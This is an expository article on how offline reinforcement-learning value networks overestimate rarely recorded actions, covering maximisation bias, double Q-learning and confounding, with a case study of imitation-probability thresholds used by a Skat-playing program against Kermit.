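# Overestimation of rarely seen actions by learned value functions, and the use of behaviour-policy probability thresholds against it

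## Action values, behaviour policies and learning from recorded decisions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent chooses an action, its environment changes, and it receives a numerical reward. The agent then adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of decisions made by a person or another program, such as hospital treatment histories or the logs of an older control system. It makes no choices of its own while learning, but must use the record to work out how to act, ideally better than whoever produced it.

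The usual tool is a neural network that estimates how well each available action will turn out. It outputs an estimate for every action, including actions that nobody in the record took in a comparable situation, and some of those estimates are far too high. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick these overestimated actions. A common remedy is to train a second network to predict what the recorded decision-maker would have done, and to forbid any action whose predicted probability is below a threshold.

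### States, returns and action values

A state, s, describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the pieces on a board or a patient's symptoms and test results. An action, a, is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the environment produces a reward, r, and a new state, s′. In many real problems, part of the situation is hidden, such as an opponent's cards, and the state then stands for whatever the agent can observe and remember.

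The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a corridor of three squares, where the only reward is 1 for stepping off the lower end. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the last square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top. If γ = 0, only the final step has any value. If γ = 1, a detour does not reduce the return, so both directions from the middle square are worth the same and the agent cannot use the values to choose between them. In a short game with one reward at the end, γ can be 1, and the return is the final score.

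A policy, π(a|s), is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The action value of a under π is the expected return from taking a in state s and following π from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | first state s, first action a, then π]

An action's value is defined only for a given policy π that is followed after it. In chess, for example, a piece sacrifice may be worth a great deal if a strong player continues the game and very little if a beginner does.

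The greedy choice is the action with the highest estimated value. For a delivery robot at a junction where turning left is worth 5, going straight 4 and turning right 1, the greedy choice under correct estimates is left. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) note in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that choosing greedily by the action values of a policy yields a new policy that is at least as good. This result is a strong justification for greedy choice, but it assumes correct values. Suppose a network estimates the three turns at 5.1, 3.9 and 6.3. The first two errors are harmless, but the third sends the robot right, which is worth 4 less than turning left. If the network had instead underestimated the right turn by the same amount, putting it at −4.3, the robot would still have gone left and lost nothing. The greedy choice depends only on which estimate is highest,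 so one large overestimate can make it wrong.

### What a log of decisions can teach

A log is a list of entries, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced those actions is the behaviour policy, β(a|s). The actions may come from one person, thousands of people or a mixture of programs, but researchers usually treat them as coming from a single unknown policy. A log supports two different kinds of learning.

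One kind is imitation, which ignores the rewards and treats the log as a classification problem, with the state as the input and the recorded action as the label. A network outputs a probability for each action and is trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For each entry, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded action, so it is about 0.5 for a probability of 0.6 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. If the log contains 1,000 visits to junctions like the robot's, with 600 left turns, 390 straight on and 10 right, the loss is lowest when the network outputs those frequencies, 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The trained network, called the imitation policy or cloned policy, is therefore an estimate of β.

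A network that acts by imitation copies bad habits along with good ones. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes imitation as often unable to surpass the behaviour policy, which is a serious drawback when the people or programs that made the recorded decisions were not experts.

The other kind of learning produces a value network, which outputs an estimated action value for each action. This is regression, because the label is a number. The simplest label is the return that followed the recorded action, and training reduces the squared difference between that return and the network's output for that action. Rebstock, Solinas and Buro (2019), in *Learning Policies from Human Data for Skat*, trained both kinds of network on records of human play in a German card game, using the final value of the game as the label for the value network. Their loss could cover only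 the action that the player took, because a log holds no outcome for the alternatives, but the network still outputs a value for each of them.

Regression on outcomes estimates the value of an action when the behaviour policy carries on afterwards. It has to wait for the end of the episode, and its labels are noisy, since a good move can precede an unlucky finish. Q-learning avoids the wait. For an entry with reward r and next state s′, it trains Q(s,a) towards the target

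r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Only r comes from the log. The rest of the target is the network's own current estimate of how good the next state is, and training an estimate towards another estimate in this way has the name bootstrapping.

In Murphy's corridor, for example, all values start at 0. In the first episode, the agent steps off the lower end, and the value of moving down from the last square becomes 1. In the second, the middle square's value is updated from the square below and becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the top square's value becomes 0.81. The updates reach one square further back in each episode, and any error in a value carries over to the values calculated from it.

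Because of the maximum in its target, Q-learning estimates the value of an action when greedy choices follow it, whoever made the choices in the log. It can therefore combine a good opening from one recorded game with a good ending from another, which regression on outcomes cannot do directly. Murphy gives the standard result for the simplest case, a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In that case, Q-learning reaches the optimal values if every state-action pair keeps recurring indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks properly. A fixed log cannot meet the first condition. The maximum also ranges over actions missing from the log, so the target itself can contain extrapolation error, which is the error in a value estimate for a state and action that the data do not cover.

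### Legality masks and support masks

A mask removes some actions before the agent chooses. The term covers two operations with different purposes, and the literature does not always distinguish them. For example, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes both masks that designers write by hand and masks that a model learns, and lists irrelevant, unavailable and unsafe actions among those a mask may exclude.

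A legality mask removes actions that the rules forbid from an agent's choices. Game-playing programs need one because their networks have a fixed list of outputs, while the legal moves change from turn to turn. For the video game Dota 2, the full list has 1,837,080 actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes masking in a network that computes a raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the mask replaces the score of every illegal action with a large negative number, such as minus 100 million. Without a mask, four actions with equal scores would each get a probability of 0.25. If the third is illegal, masking changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. An agent that acts on values can be masked by leaving illegal actions out of the maximum.

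A support mask removes actions that are legal but unfamiliar. The support of the behaviour policy in a state is the set of actions it takes there with probability above zero or, in practice, above some chosen minimum. Out-of-distribution actions are those outside the support, or so rare in similar states that the data carry almost no information about them. All three of the robot's turns are legal, but the right turn's share of the log is only 0.01. A support mask with a minimum of 0.05 would delete it, and the greedy choice between the other two would correctly be the left turn. If the site's rules also forbade reversing, a legality mask would delete that option however often it appeared in the log.

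A value network has no data on illegal actions either, but the legality mask already excludes them. The problem comes from legal moves that the recorded players never made.

A legality mask is also more reliable than a support mask. The rules of a game determine exactly which moves are legal, so a correct legality mask never removes a usable move. A support mask depends on an estimate of β, which would change if the data came from other players, and it can remove the best action in a state simply because the recorded decision-makers overlooked it.

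When a program masks both illegal actions and actions with low imitation probability, the order of the steps affects which actions remain. Rebstock and colleagues first rescale the imitation probabilities so that those of the legal actions sum to 1, then compare each with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose an imitation network wrongly puts 0.2 of its probability on illegal moves and gives some legal move 0.09. Rescaling raises that move's probability to 0.09 / 0.8, or about 0.11, so the program keeps a move it would otherwise have removed.

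### Learning without trial and error

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish offline learning from two settings in which the agent keeps acting during training. In classic online learning, the agent learns from data that its current policy has just produced. In classic off-policy learning, it also reuses older data while adding new experience. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset and acts only after training has finished. This restriction is reasonable because no hospital would let a half-trained policy treat patients, and practice conversations with live customers are expensive at the scale that training needs.

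The restriction would matter little if the learned policy only had to repeat the recorded decisions. But to do better than the behaviour policy, it must sometimes act differently, and Levine and colleagues identify the resulting "what if" questions as the central difficulty of the field.

An agent that learns online can correct an overestimate by trying the action it overrates. The robot with estimates of 5.1, 3.9 and 6.3 would turn right, because that action has the highest estimate, and receive a return of 1. If each update moves the estimate halfway towards the observed return, the value of turning right falls to 3.65 after a single trial, and at the next such junction the robot goes left. Underestimates last longer, because a greedy agent never tries an action it rates too low, so online algorithms make some choices at random. Offline, the robot cannot try the right turn during training,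 so it still rates it at 6.3 when training ends and discovers the error only in use, if at all.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this feedback helps by training pairs of agents on Atari video games with a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks. Both agents in a pair had the same architecture and learned from the same batches of data in the same order, but only one, the active agent, played the games that produced the data. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps of play, the two agents' greedy choices differed in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games, and in about 12 of the games the passive network greatly overestimated some action values.

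Ostrovski and colleagues then let the passive agent play too and added its games to its training data. When these games made up 10–20% of the data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it closed. Mixing the two agents' games also makes the data more varied, so the experiment does not separate the effect of correcting errors by trial from the effect of broader coverage. Broader coverage alone seems to help less, though, because giving the passive agent a larger store of the active agent's games mostly delayed the decline in its performance rather than preventing it.

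The failure also occurs without Q-learning. In another version of the experiment, the team froze a trained agent, let it keep playing, and trained an exact copy of it on those games by regression on the observed returns. The copy's predictions were accurate for the actions the frozen agent usually took but badly wrong for some of the others, and its performance collapsed.

Imitation also suffers when the learner cannot try out its actions. Levine and colleagues review a result about a learner that has the correct action for every state in its log but still errs at a small rate ε in states of that kind. Over H decisions, the best available upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to states unlike any in the log, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner can instead visit the states that its own policy reaches and receive the correct action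 there, the bound grows with Hε. For 100 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake, ignoring constant factors. These are worst cases, and an actual imitator may do far better.

Plain Q-learning on a fixed log sometimes works too. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a robotic system that learned to grasp objects by sight from about 500,000 logged attempts, without special protection against unfamiliar actions. Further practice on the robots improved it considerably.

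## How a network comes to overvalue actions it has rarely seen

Inflated values originate in the loss function and can occur without Q-learning. Rebstock and colleagues trained a Skat value network only on the results of finished games, yet they describe its values for some legal choices as "meaningless", and these values could be higher than those supported by data.

### Outputs without labels

A value network of this kind passes the state through several shared layers, which turn it into a list of numbers h(s), called features. Each action has its own weights wₐ and its own constant bₐ, and the estimate for action a is

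Q(s,a) = wₐ · h(s) + bₐ

The Skat network that chooses the type of game has seven such outputs on top of five shared layers. Suppose a player declared clubs and won 24 points, and the network's output for clubs with that hand is 10. The loss for this entry is (10 − 24)² = 196, and training adjusts the weights to raise the output for clubs. The other six outputs do not appear in the loss, so it is 196 whether the output for diamonds is 5 or 5,000.

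The six outputs still change, because an update that improves the clubs estimate also changes the shared layers and therefore h(s). Only entries in which somebody took an action can correct that action's output, and those entries may all come from quite different states.

If an action never appears in the data, a table of values keeps its starting value for that action, often 0. In a network, the weights specific to that action keep their random starting values while the features feeding into them change, so the output is more or less arbitrary. Even a value of 0 can lead a greedy policy to choose the unseen action, for example in a bad state where every recorded action is worth between −20 and −50.

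Testing the network on held-out games does not reveal the problem, because those games, like the training games, contain only choices that people made. Rebstock and colleagues report a mean squared error of 898 on test data and 855 on training data, or a typical error of about 30 points in both cases. They consider this reasonable for a game with such large and variable scores. But the network could be wrong by hundreds of points on every action the players did not choose and get the same test result.

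An experiment by Ostrovski and colleagues supports the view that the problem comes from actions missing from the data. In their pairs of Atari agents, they made the active agent choose at random more often, which put more of its less favoured actions into the data. The passive agent's score, as a fraction of the active agent's, rose substantially. They also made the game itself random by sometimes repeating the previous action in place of the chosen one, which adds variety without adding new actions to the data. This had no substantial effect.

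### A sample chosen for success

People usually take an unusual action because the situation suits it, so the few results recorded for that action are better than it would achieve elsewhere. These few entries would do less harm if they came from situations picked at random.

Null Ouvert is a rare Skat contract in which the declaring player lays their cards face up and must lose all ten tricks. The player wins 46 points if it succeeds and loses 92 if it fails. Sensible players declare it only with cards so low that the opponents can hardly force them to win a trick. Suppose players who choose Null Ouvert win 90% of the time, so its recorded mean is 0.9 × 46 − 0.1 × 92 = +32.2. Suppose also that an ordinary hand would win Null Ouvert 5% of the time and a clubs game, worth 24 points, 80% of the time.

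| Contract and hand | If won | If lost | Chance of winning | True value | Estimate if the network carries over the recorded mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Null Ouvert, suitable hand | +46 | −92 | 90% | +32.2 | +32.2 |
| Null Ouvert, ordinary hand | +46 | −92 | 5% | −85.1 | +32.2 |
| Clubs, ordinary hand | +24 | −48 | 80% | +9.6 | +9.6 |

With the ordinary hand, the estimate for Null Ouvert is 117.3 points too high. The greedy choice is Null Ouvert, which scores an average of 94.7 points less than clubs.

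If one hand in 50 suits Null Ouvert and players had declared it regardless of their cards, the recorded mean would have been −82.8, and a network trained on those games would not have learned to value it highly. The actual mean was +32.2, and the entire difference comes from the players' good judgement about when to declare it.

More games of the same kind would not supply the missing data. The Skat data include 1.46 million discards from Null and Null Ouvert games together, out of about 22 million for all contracts, so even a contract with a tiny share can have many thousands of entries. Those entries make the estimate very precise for hands on which people choose that contract, but they add no data about ordinary hands.

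Rebstock and colleagues use Null Ouvert to explain why their purely greedy player failed, but the player declared it in only 0.3% of games, so that mistake does not show up in their game counts. Its obvious fault was playing 96% of its suit games without picking up the two face-down cards. Declining those cards also suits strong hands, so the same mechanism may well be responsible, though the experiment does not isolate it.

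Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* provides a clearer case. It describes NeuroChess, a program that learned to evaluate chess positions largely from grandmaster games. In a typical game, NeuroChess brought its queen to the centre of the board within three moves, which is usually a poor way to open. According to Thrun, grandmasters move the queen there when it is safe, so central queens go together with wins in the database, and the program "falsely deduces" that a central queen is good. The effect disappeared when NeuroChess played more of its training games against itself, presumably because its own unsafe queen moves then entered the data along with their results, but training took drastically longer. NeuroChess learned values of positions rather than actions, and partly by bootstrapping, but its favourable sample arose in the same way as the one for Null Ouvert.

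### From suitable hands to unsuitable ones

The log contains too little information to determine whether an ordinary hand should get +32.2 or a lower value. Suppose, to simplify, that only the number of high cards matters and that every recorded Null Ouvert hand has at most one. A flat line at about 32 fits these hands, and so does a curve that stays level up to one high card and then drops steeply. The two have nearly the same loss, but at six high cards they may differ by more than 100 points. Which one training produces depends on the network's design and starting weights, and very little on the rules of Skat.

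There is some evidence that networks tend towards the flat line. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually drifted towards a constant close to the best single prediction possible without using the input. Under squared error, this is the mean of the training labels. The pattern held across eight image and text datasets and three loss functions. Kang and colleagues trace it to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so that constants such as bₐ dominate the output. In a value network whose loss covers only the action taken, the best constant for each output is the mean recorded result of that action, which for Null Ouvert is +32.2.

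Skat only partly matches those experiments, which used unfamiliar inputs. The network has trained on millions of ordinary Skat hands for its other outputs, so only the combination of such a hand with Null Ouvert is new, and the signals need not weaken. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern, including inputs designed to fool a network. The recorded mean is therefore a plausible default for an unsuitable hand, but the actual estimate may be higher or lower.

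In the example, the network could choose correctly even if its estimate for Null Ouvert were badly wrong. Lowering that estimate by only 22.6 points, about a fifth of the overestimate, would be enough for clubs to have the higher estimate. A real network's estimates may be accurate enough for most hands, but the greedy choice is wrong on the rest.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

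Even errors with no tendency in either direction produce overestimates once an agent takes a maximum. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the effect can be. Suppose n actions have the same true value, and each estimate contains an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and +ε. On average, the n errors divide this range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the largest error lies one gap, or 2ε/(n + 1), below the top. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

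ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

For two actions, this is a third of ε. For seven, it is three quarters.

Normally distributed errors behave similarly. With seven equally good actions and independent errors of standard deviation 10, the highest estimate is about 13.5 too high on average. With two actions it is 5.6 too high, and with 100 it is 25.1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average, for an action fixed in advance. The bias appears because the agent uses the estimates to choose the action. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, describe the same effect in decision analysis, where people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect its actual value to be lower than the estimate.

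The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered m equally good actions whose value estimates have errors that sum to zero and have a mean square of C. They proved that the highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For seven actions with a root-mean-square error of 10, this minimum is 4.1, which occurs when six estimates are 4.1 too high and the seventh is 24.5 too low.

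Gaps in the data can also cause overestimation, even without noise or bootstrapping. In a second demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions the same true value in every state and fitted a separate polynomial to each action. The labels were exactly correct, but each action had none for a different pair of neighbouring states. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every labelled point but strayed further from the true value in between, so the overestimates grew.

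The actions in these examples all have errors of similar size, but in a log, rare actions have larger errors than common ones. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with simulated linear regressions, in which fewer observations put the fitted line further from the true one and widen the range of uncertainty around it. Suppose that single outcomes have a standard deviation of 30, and that in some state six actions have 100 recorded outcomes each and a seventh has one. The standard error of the average outcome is then 3 for each common action and 30 for the rare one. If all seven are equally good, the greedy choice is the rare action about 45% of the time, rather than one time in seven. When it is, its estimate is about 26 points too high on average, even though the recorded outcomes were not selected for being favourable.

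Thrun and Schwartz expected little overestimation in games, because a position usually offers few good moves and the bias disappears when the best action leads by more than the errors. This is reasonable if the errors are small, but in the Null Ouvert example the error is 117.3 points, which is larger than the 94.7-point lead of clubs over Null Ouvert.

Removing the maximum from training does not solve the problem either. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) trained networks to estimate the behaviour policy's value, with no maximum in the target, and chose actions greedily only when the finished agent acted. They point out that even this one greedy step relies on extrapolated values. Their argument covers rarely recorded actions as well as unrecorded ones, because networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit under-represented cases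 poorly.

### What double Q-learning corrects

The best-known remedy for maximisation bias comes from van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*. The algorithm keeps two value functions, A and B, and trains them on separate experiences. When it updates A, it lets A choose the best next action and takes that action's value from B. The target is

r + γ Qᴮ(s′,a*)

where a* is the action with the highest Qᴬ in s′. Updates to B swap the roles.

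In the example of seven equally good actions, A's highest estimate is 13.5 too high on average. B's errors are independent of A's, so B's estimate for the same action is right on average. If the actions differ in value, A sometimes chooses a worse one, so the target is too low on average.

Van Hasselt tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds that each updated every action, ordinary Q-learning with one common learning-rate schedule valued every bet at more than 20 dollars, partly because each overestimate fed into later targets. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. Every bet had plenty of data, and the errors came from chance outcomes, which separate samples can cancel.

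Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver later adapted the idea to deep networks. Their Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. This reduced overestimation in Atari games and led to much better scores in several of them. But *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

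Training two networks on separate samples cannot cancel an error that both samples share. If two Skat networks train on different halves of the log, the Null Ouvert games in each half were played with well-chosen hands and have a recorded mean near +32.2. When network A picks Null Ouvert for an ordinary hand, network B is likely to overvalue it too. Splitting the log also leaves each network with half as many examples of every rare action. Van Hasselt's proof that double Q-learning reaches the optimal values assumes unlimited experience of every action in every state, as does the proof for ordinary Q-learning. In plain regression on game results, the target contains no maximum for double Q-learning to correct. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents failed even though they used Double DQN.

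### Undervalued actions and the chooser's reasons

Extrapolation error can also make an action look worse than it is. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, note that the error is not necessarily positive, but becomes a persistent overestimate when combined with maximisation. If players save an action for desperate positions, the data will make it look worse than it is. For example, an ice hockey team that is losing near the end of a match may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Most such teams still lose, so the move's recorded results are poor even if it improved their chances.

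Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an emergency action returns −50 on average in desperate positions, where the usual action would return −60. In normal positions the emergency action would return +15 and the usual one +10. If the network predicts −50 for the emergency action in normal positions too, the agent never chooses it there and gives up 5 points each time. This mistake loses far fewer points than declaring Null Ouvert with the wrong hand, but it also keeps the agent from finding an improvement that the recorded players missed.

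The same log can cause an overestimate in the desperate positions. If nearly everyone takes the emergency action there, the usual action is rare, and the network may value it at +10, as in normal positions, instead of −60. The agent then takes the usual action when it should take the emergency one. An action's overall frequency in the log is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its estimated value is in a particular state.

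Statisticians call this problem confounding. A confounder is a factor that influences both the choice and the result. For example, low cards lead a player to declare Null Ouvert and also help the contract succeed. Confounding can also make an action look worse than it is, as when doctors reserve a drug for their sickest patients, whose deaths make the drug seem less effective. In both cases, the average result mixes the effect of the action with the effect of whatever prompted it.

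*Optimal Policy Learning with Observational Data in Multi-Action Scenarios* (2024) describes a statistical counterpart of the value network. The method fits one regression per action to the cases that received that action, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. It is sound only under certain assumptions. Causal inference normally requires that the recorded state contain every factor that influenced both the choice and the result, and that decision-makers take every action at least occasionally in every kind of state.

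The Null Ouvert example violates only the second condition. The record includes the hand, which is the player's reason for declaring, so a network could learn the hand's effect if people sometimes declared the contract with bad cards. Designers can also accidentally leave a reason out of a network's input. NeuroChess received each position as a list of hand-made features, which Thrun calls incomplete, so the list may not have fully distinguished positions with a safe queen from positions with an exposed one.

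Overestimation is harder to deal with when the log does not record a reason for the player's choice. Suppose only the strongest players declare Null Ouvert with borderline hands, and the log does not identify the players. The results for those hands then partly reflect how well these players play after the declaration, and a weaker program that makes the same declaration will win less often than the network predicts. This error can occur even if the log contains thousands of games with similar hands, and more games from the same players would not correct it. The imitation probability could also be high even though the estimate is wrong.

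## The probability threshold in the card game Skat

Rebstock and colleagues, whose Skat study supplied the Null Ouvert example, also tested a remedy. Their best program considers only the choices that people would make reasonably often with the same cards, and picks the one with the highest estimate from a value network.

### The decisions before the first card

Skat is a three-player game with 32 cards. Each player receives ten, and the remaining two, called the skat, lie face down. The players bid for the right to play alone against the other two. The winner, called the soloist, must declare a game worth at least the winning bid or lose automatically. Before declaring, the soloist may pick up the skat and discard any two cards. A soloist who leaves the skat face down plays a "hand" game, which is worth more but must be played with the original ten cards.

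In the four suit games and in grand, the soloist needs at least 61 of the 120 card points. Each card's points depend on its rank, and an ace, for example, is worth 11. In null games, the soloist must lose every trick. Suit games have base values from 9 to 12 and grand has 24. A multiplier raises these values according to the soloist's jacks and any extra conditions, such as playing hand. Null games have fixed values. *Challenging Human Supremacy in Skat* (Edelkamp, 2019) lists them as 23 for plain null and 46 for null ouvert, rising to 35 and 59 if the soloist leaves the skat on the table.

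In tournaments, the soloist gains 50 points plus the game value for a win. If the soloist is defeated, they lose 50 points plus twice the game value, and each defender gains 40 points.

### Imitation networks and value networks

The training data came from a German Skat server. Anyone could play there, so the players' skill varied widely, according to Rebstock's (2019) master's thesis on the same work, *Improving AI in Skat through Human Imitation and Policy Based Inference*. Each decision had its own imitation network, which took the player's cards, seat and the relevant bids as input.

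| Decision | Network outputs | Training decisions (millions) | Accuracy on test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest bid, first round | 67 | 23.2 | 83.2% |
| Highest bid, second round | 67 | 23.2 | 80.1% |
| Pick up the skat or declare a hand game | 13 | 23.2 | 97.3% |
| Declare a game after picking up | 7 | 21.8 | 85.1% |
| Discard two cards (six networks) | 496 | 1.5 to 6.2 each | 70.3% to 83.2% |

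The network's 97.3% accuracy may be only slightly better than always predicting "pick up". Only players who picked up the skat went on to the separate declaration step, and the training sets for the two steps differ by 1.4 million decisions. If hand games account for that difference, players picked up the skat about 94% of the time.

The bidding networks were trained to imitate logged bids, but the winner of the bidding stops when the others pass, so the log does not show how high that player would have gone. The team therefore trained the networks only on players who had passed, whose limits are known. To make the program bid higher, they added up the predicted probabilities from the lowest bid upwards and set the program's limit at the first bid where the total reached a chosen threshold, A. If the total is 0.75 at a bid of 18, 0.82 at 20, 0.87 at 22 and 0.91 at 23, the program will bid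 up to 22 with A = 0.85 and up to 23 with A = 0.89.

Even with better bidding, the program still copied people's choice of game, and people seemed too cautious, declaring far fewer grands than Kermit, the strongest Skat program of the time. Suppose a soloist could win a clubs game worth 24 with probability 95%, or a grand worth 48 with probability 90%. If the 40 points the defenders get when the soloist loses are counted as a further loss, clubs averages 0.95 × 74 − 0.05 × 138 = 63.4 points and grand averages 0.90 × 98 − 0.10 × 186 = 69.6. The grand is the better choice even though it loses twice as often, and a network that only imitates cautious players will tend not to choose it.

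For this reason the team trained two value networks, one for the pick-up decision and one for the declaration. Each learned from the final value of the game to the soloist. The mean squared error on test games was 623 for the pick-up network and 898 for the declaration network.

The scale of these values is not entirely clear. Rebstock describes the labels as tournament points, with 40 more subtracted after a loss. On that scale, even the lowest-value game, worth 18, gives +68 for a win and −126 for a loss, a difference of 194. If every hand had a 90% chance of winning, luck alone would produce a mean squared error of at least 0.9 × 0.1 × 194², or about 3,400. Plain game values fit the reported errors much better. For a game worth 24 that the soloist wins 80% of the time, luck contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 72², or about 830. The threshold works the same way on either scale because it depends only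 on probabilities.

### How the threshold works

To keep meaningless estimates out of the choice, Rebstock and colleagues replaced each value Q(s,a) with

Q_λ(s,a) = Q(s,a) if p(a|s) ≥ λ, and −∞ otherwise

where p(a|s) is the imitation probability, rescaled so that the legal actions sum to 1. They set λ to 0.1. The program then takes the action with the highest Q_λ. This is an absolute threshold, since it compares every probability with the same fixed number, whereas a relative threshold compares it with the probability of the likeliest action.

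The next table applies the rule to the Null Ouvert example, using plain game values and made-up imitation probabilities. It omits the least likely declarations.

| Hand | Declaration | Imitation probability | Estimated value | Value after the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Clubs | 0.80 | +9.6 | +9.6 |
| Ordinary | Spades | 0.15 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Ordinary | Null Ouvert | 0.002 | +32.2 | −∞ |
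| Suitable | Null Ouvert | 0.70 | +32.2 | +32.2 |
| Suitable | Null | 0.20 | +19.6 | +19.6 |

With the ordinary hand, the program declares clubs. The value network still overestimates Null Ouvert by 117.3 points, but the error no longer affects the choice. With the suitable hand, Null Ouvert passes the threshold and the program declares it. Banning Null Ouvert entirely would also have prevented the mistake, but the program could not then have declared its best game on the suitable hand.

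The value network affects the program's choice only when people's choices vary. If one action has an imitation probability above 0.9, every other action must be below 0.1, so the program does what people usually do. This is probably the norm at the pick-up step, where people nearly always make the same choice.

Rebstock and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that, with a large enough dataset, a probability above the threshold indicates enough relevant examples to trust the value. They need this assumption because the probability estimates an action's share of the examples, not their number. If the log contains 10,000 hands much like the present one, a probability of 0.1 corresponds to 1,000 examples of the action. If it contains only five such hands, the imitation network is itself extrapolating, and a probability of 0.1 is little evidence of how much data the value network had. The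 assumption is more plausible in Skat than in many other settings because the dataset contains over 20 million decisions and there are only seven possible declarations.

### Whether an action always remains

The team had no theoretical reason for choosing exactly 0.1, except that it was low enough to guarantee "a value we are confident in". Part of this claim is easy to check. The probabilities of the n legal actions sum to 1, so the most likely action has a probability of at least 1/n. At least one action therefore always remains if λ is no greater than 1/n.

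A threshold of 0.1 can never remove all seven declarations, because the most likely one always has a probability of at least 1/7, or 0.143. For the 13 options at the pick-up step, that minimum is only 1/13, or 0.077. If the imitation network gave all 13 the same probability, every value would become minus infinity and the program would have no basis for choosing. This can happen only when at least 11 options are legal and none reaches 0.1. The network predicts the human choice 97.3% of the time, so this will almost never happen, and a program can prevent it entirely by always keeping the most likely action.

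The gap would matter more for discards, where a soloist chooses among 66 pairs of cards, so 1/n is about 0.015. The team did not use the threshold for discards and selected them with the imitation networks instead.

The calculation guarantees that at least one action will pass the threshold, but that action's estimated value may still be wrong. Confidence in the estimate depends on the assumption about the amount of data.

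### Tournaments against Kermit

The opponent, Kermit, also learned from human games. Buro, Long and colleagues built it in *Improving State Evaluation, Inference, and Search in Trick-Based Card Games* (2009), using tables from 22 million human games to estimate the soloist's chance of winning from the hand, the discard and the game type. To decide whether to bid, Kermit considers all 231 pairs of cards that could be in the skat, finds the best game type and discard for each, and averages the estimated chances of winning. It bids if the average is at least 0.6. When playing cards, it deals the hidden cards at random many times, works out the best play for each deal as if everyone could see all the cards, and combines the results. The 2019 tournaments used a version that guesses the hidden cards better, an improvement from *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games*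 (2019).

Each tournament had 5,000 matches between two programs. A match consisted of six games, one for each way to fill the three seats using both programs, and all tournaments used the same deals. Both sides played their cards using Kermit's method, so the programs differed only in bidding, picking up, declaring and discarding. The scores below are tournament points per game.

| How the program chose its game | Bidding level A | Program | Kermit | Difference |
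| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest value, no threshold | 0.89 | −41.29 | 34.29 | −75.59 |
| Imitation, sampled from the probabilities | none | 19.17 | 23.31 | −4.14 |
| Imitation, likeliest action | none | 20.61 | 22.70 | −2.10 |
| Imitation, likeliest action | 0.925 | 22.41 | 22.58 | −0.18 |
| Imitation, likeliest action | 0.89 | 22.87 | 22.50 | +0.37 |
| Imitation, likeliest action | 0.85 | 22.97 | 22.56 | +0.41 |
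| Highest value above the threshold | 0.925 | 23.04 | 22.29 | +0.75 |
| Highest value above the threshold | 0.89 | 23.28 | 22.31 | +0.97 |
| Highest value above the threshold | 0.85 | 23.59 | 22.42 | +1.17 |

The three programs with A = 0.89 are the most informative to compare because they bid identically, and each was soloist in 33.8% of games. Adding the threshold to greedy choice turned a deficit of 75.59 points into a lead of 0.97. The program's own score rose by 64.57 points per game, or about 190 for each game it played as soloist. Winning and losing a suit game worth 36 differ by 208 points, so the greedy program must have lost a large share of the games that the program with the threshold won.

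The threshold probably achieved this by reducing hand games, which the greedy program chose often. People rarely play hand games, so the threshold would remove most of them at the pick-up step. It did not suppress Null Ouvert, which the thresholded program declared in 1.4% of all games, more often than the greedy program did. The team applied the threshold to both decisions together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

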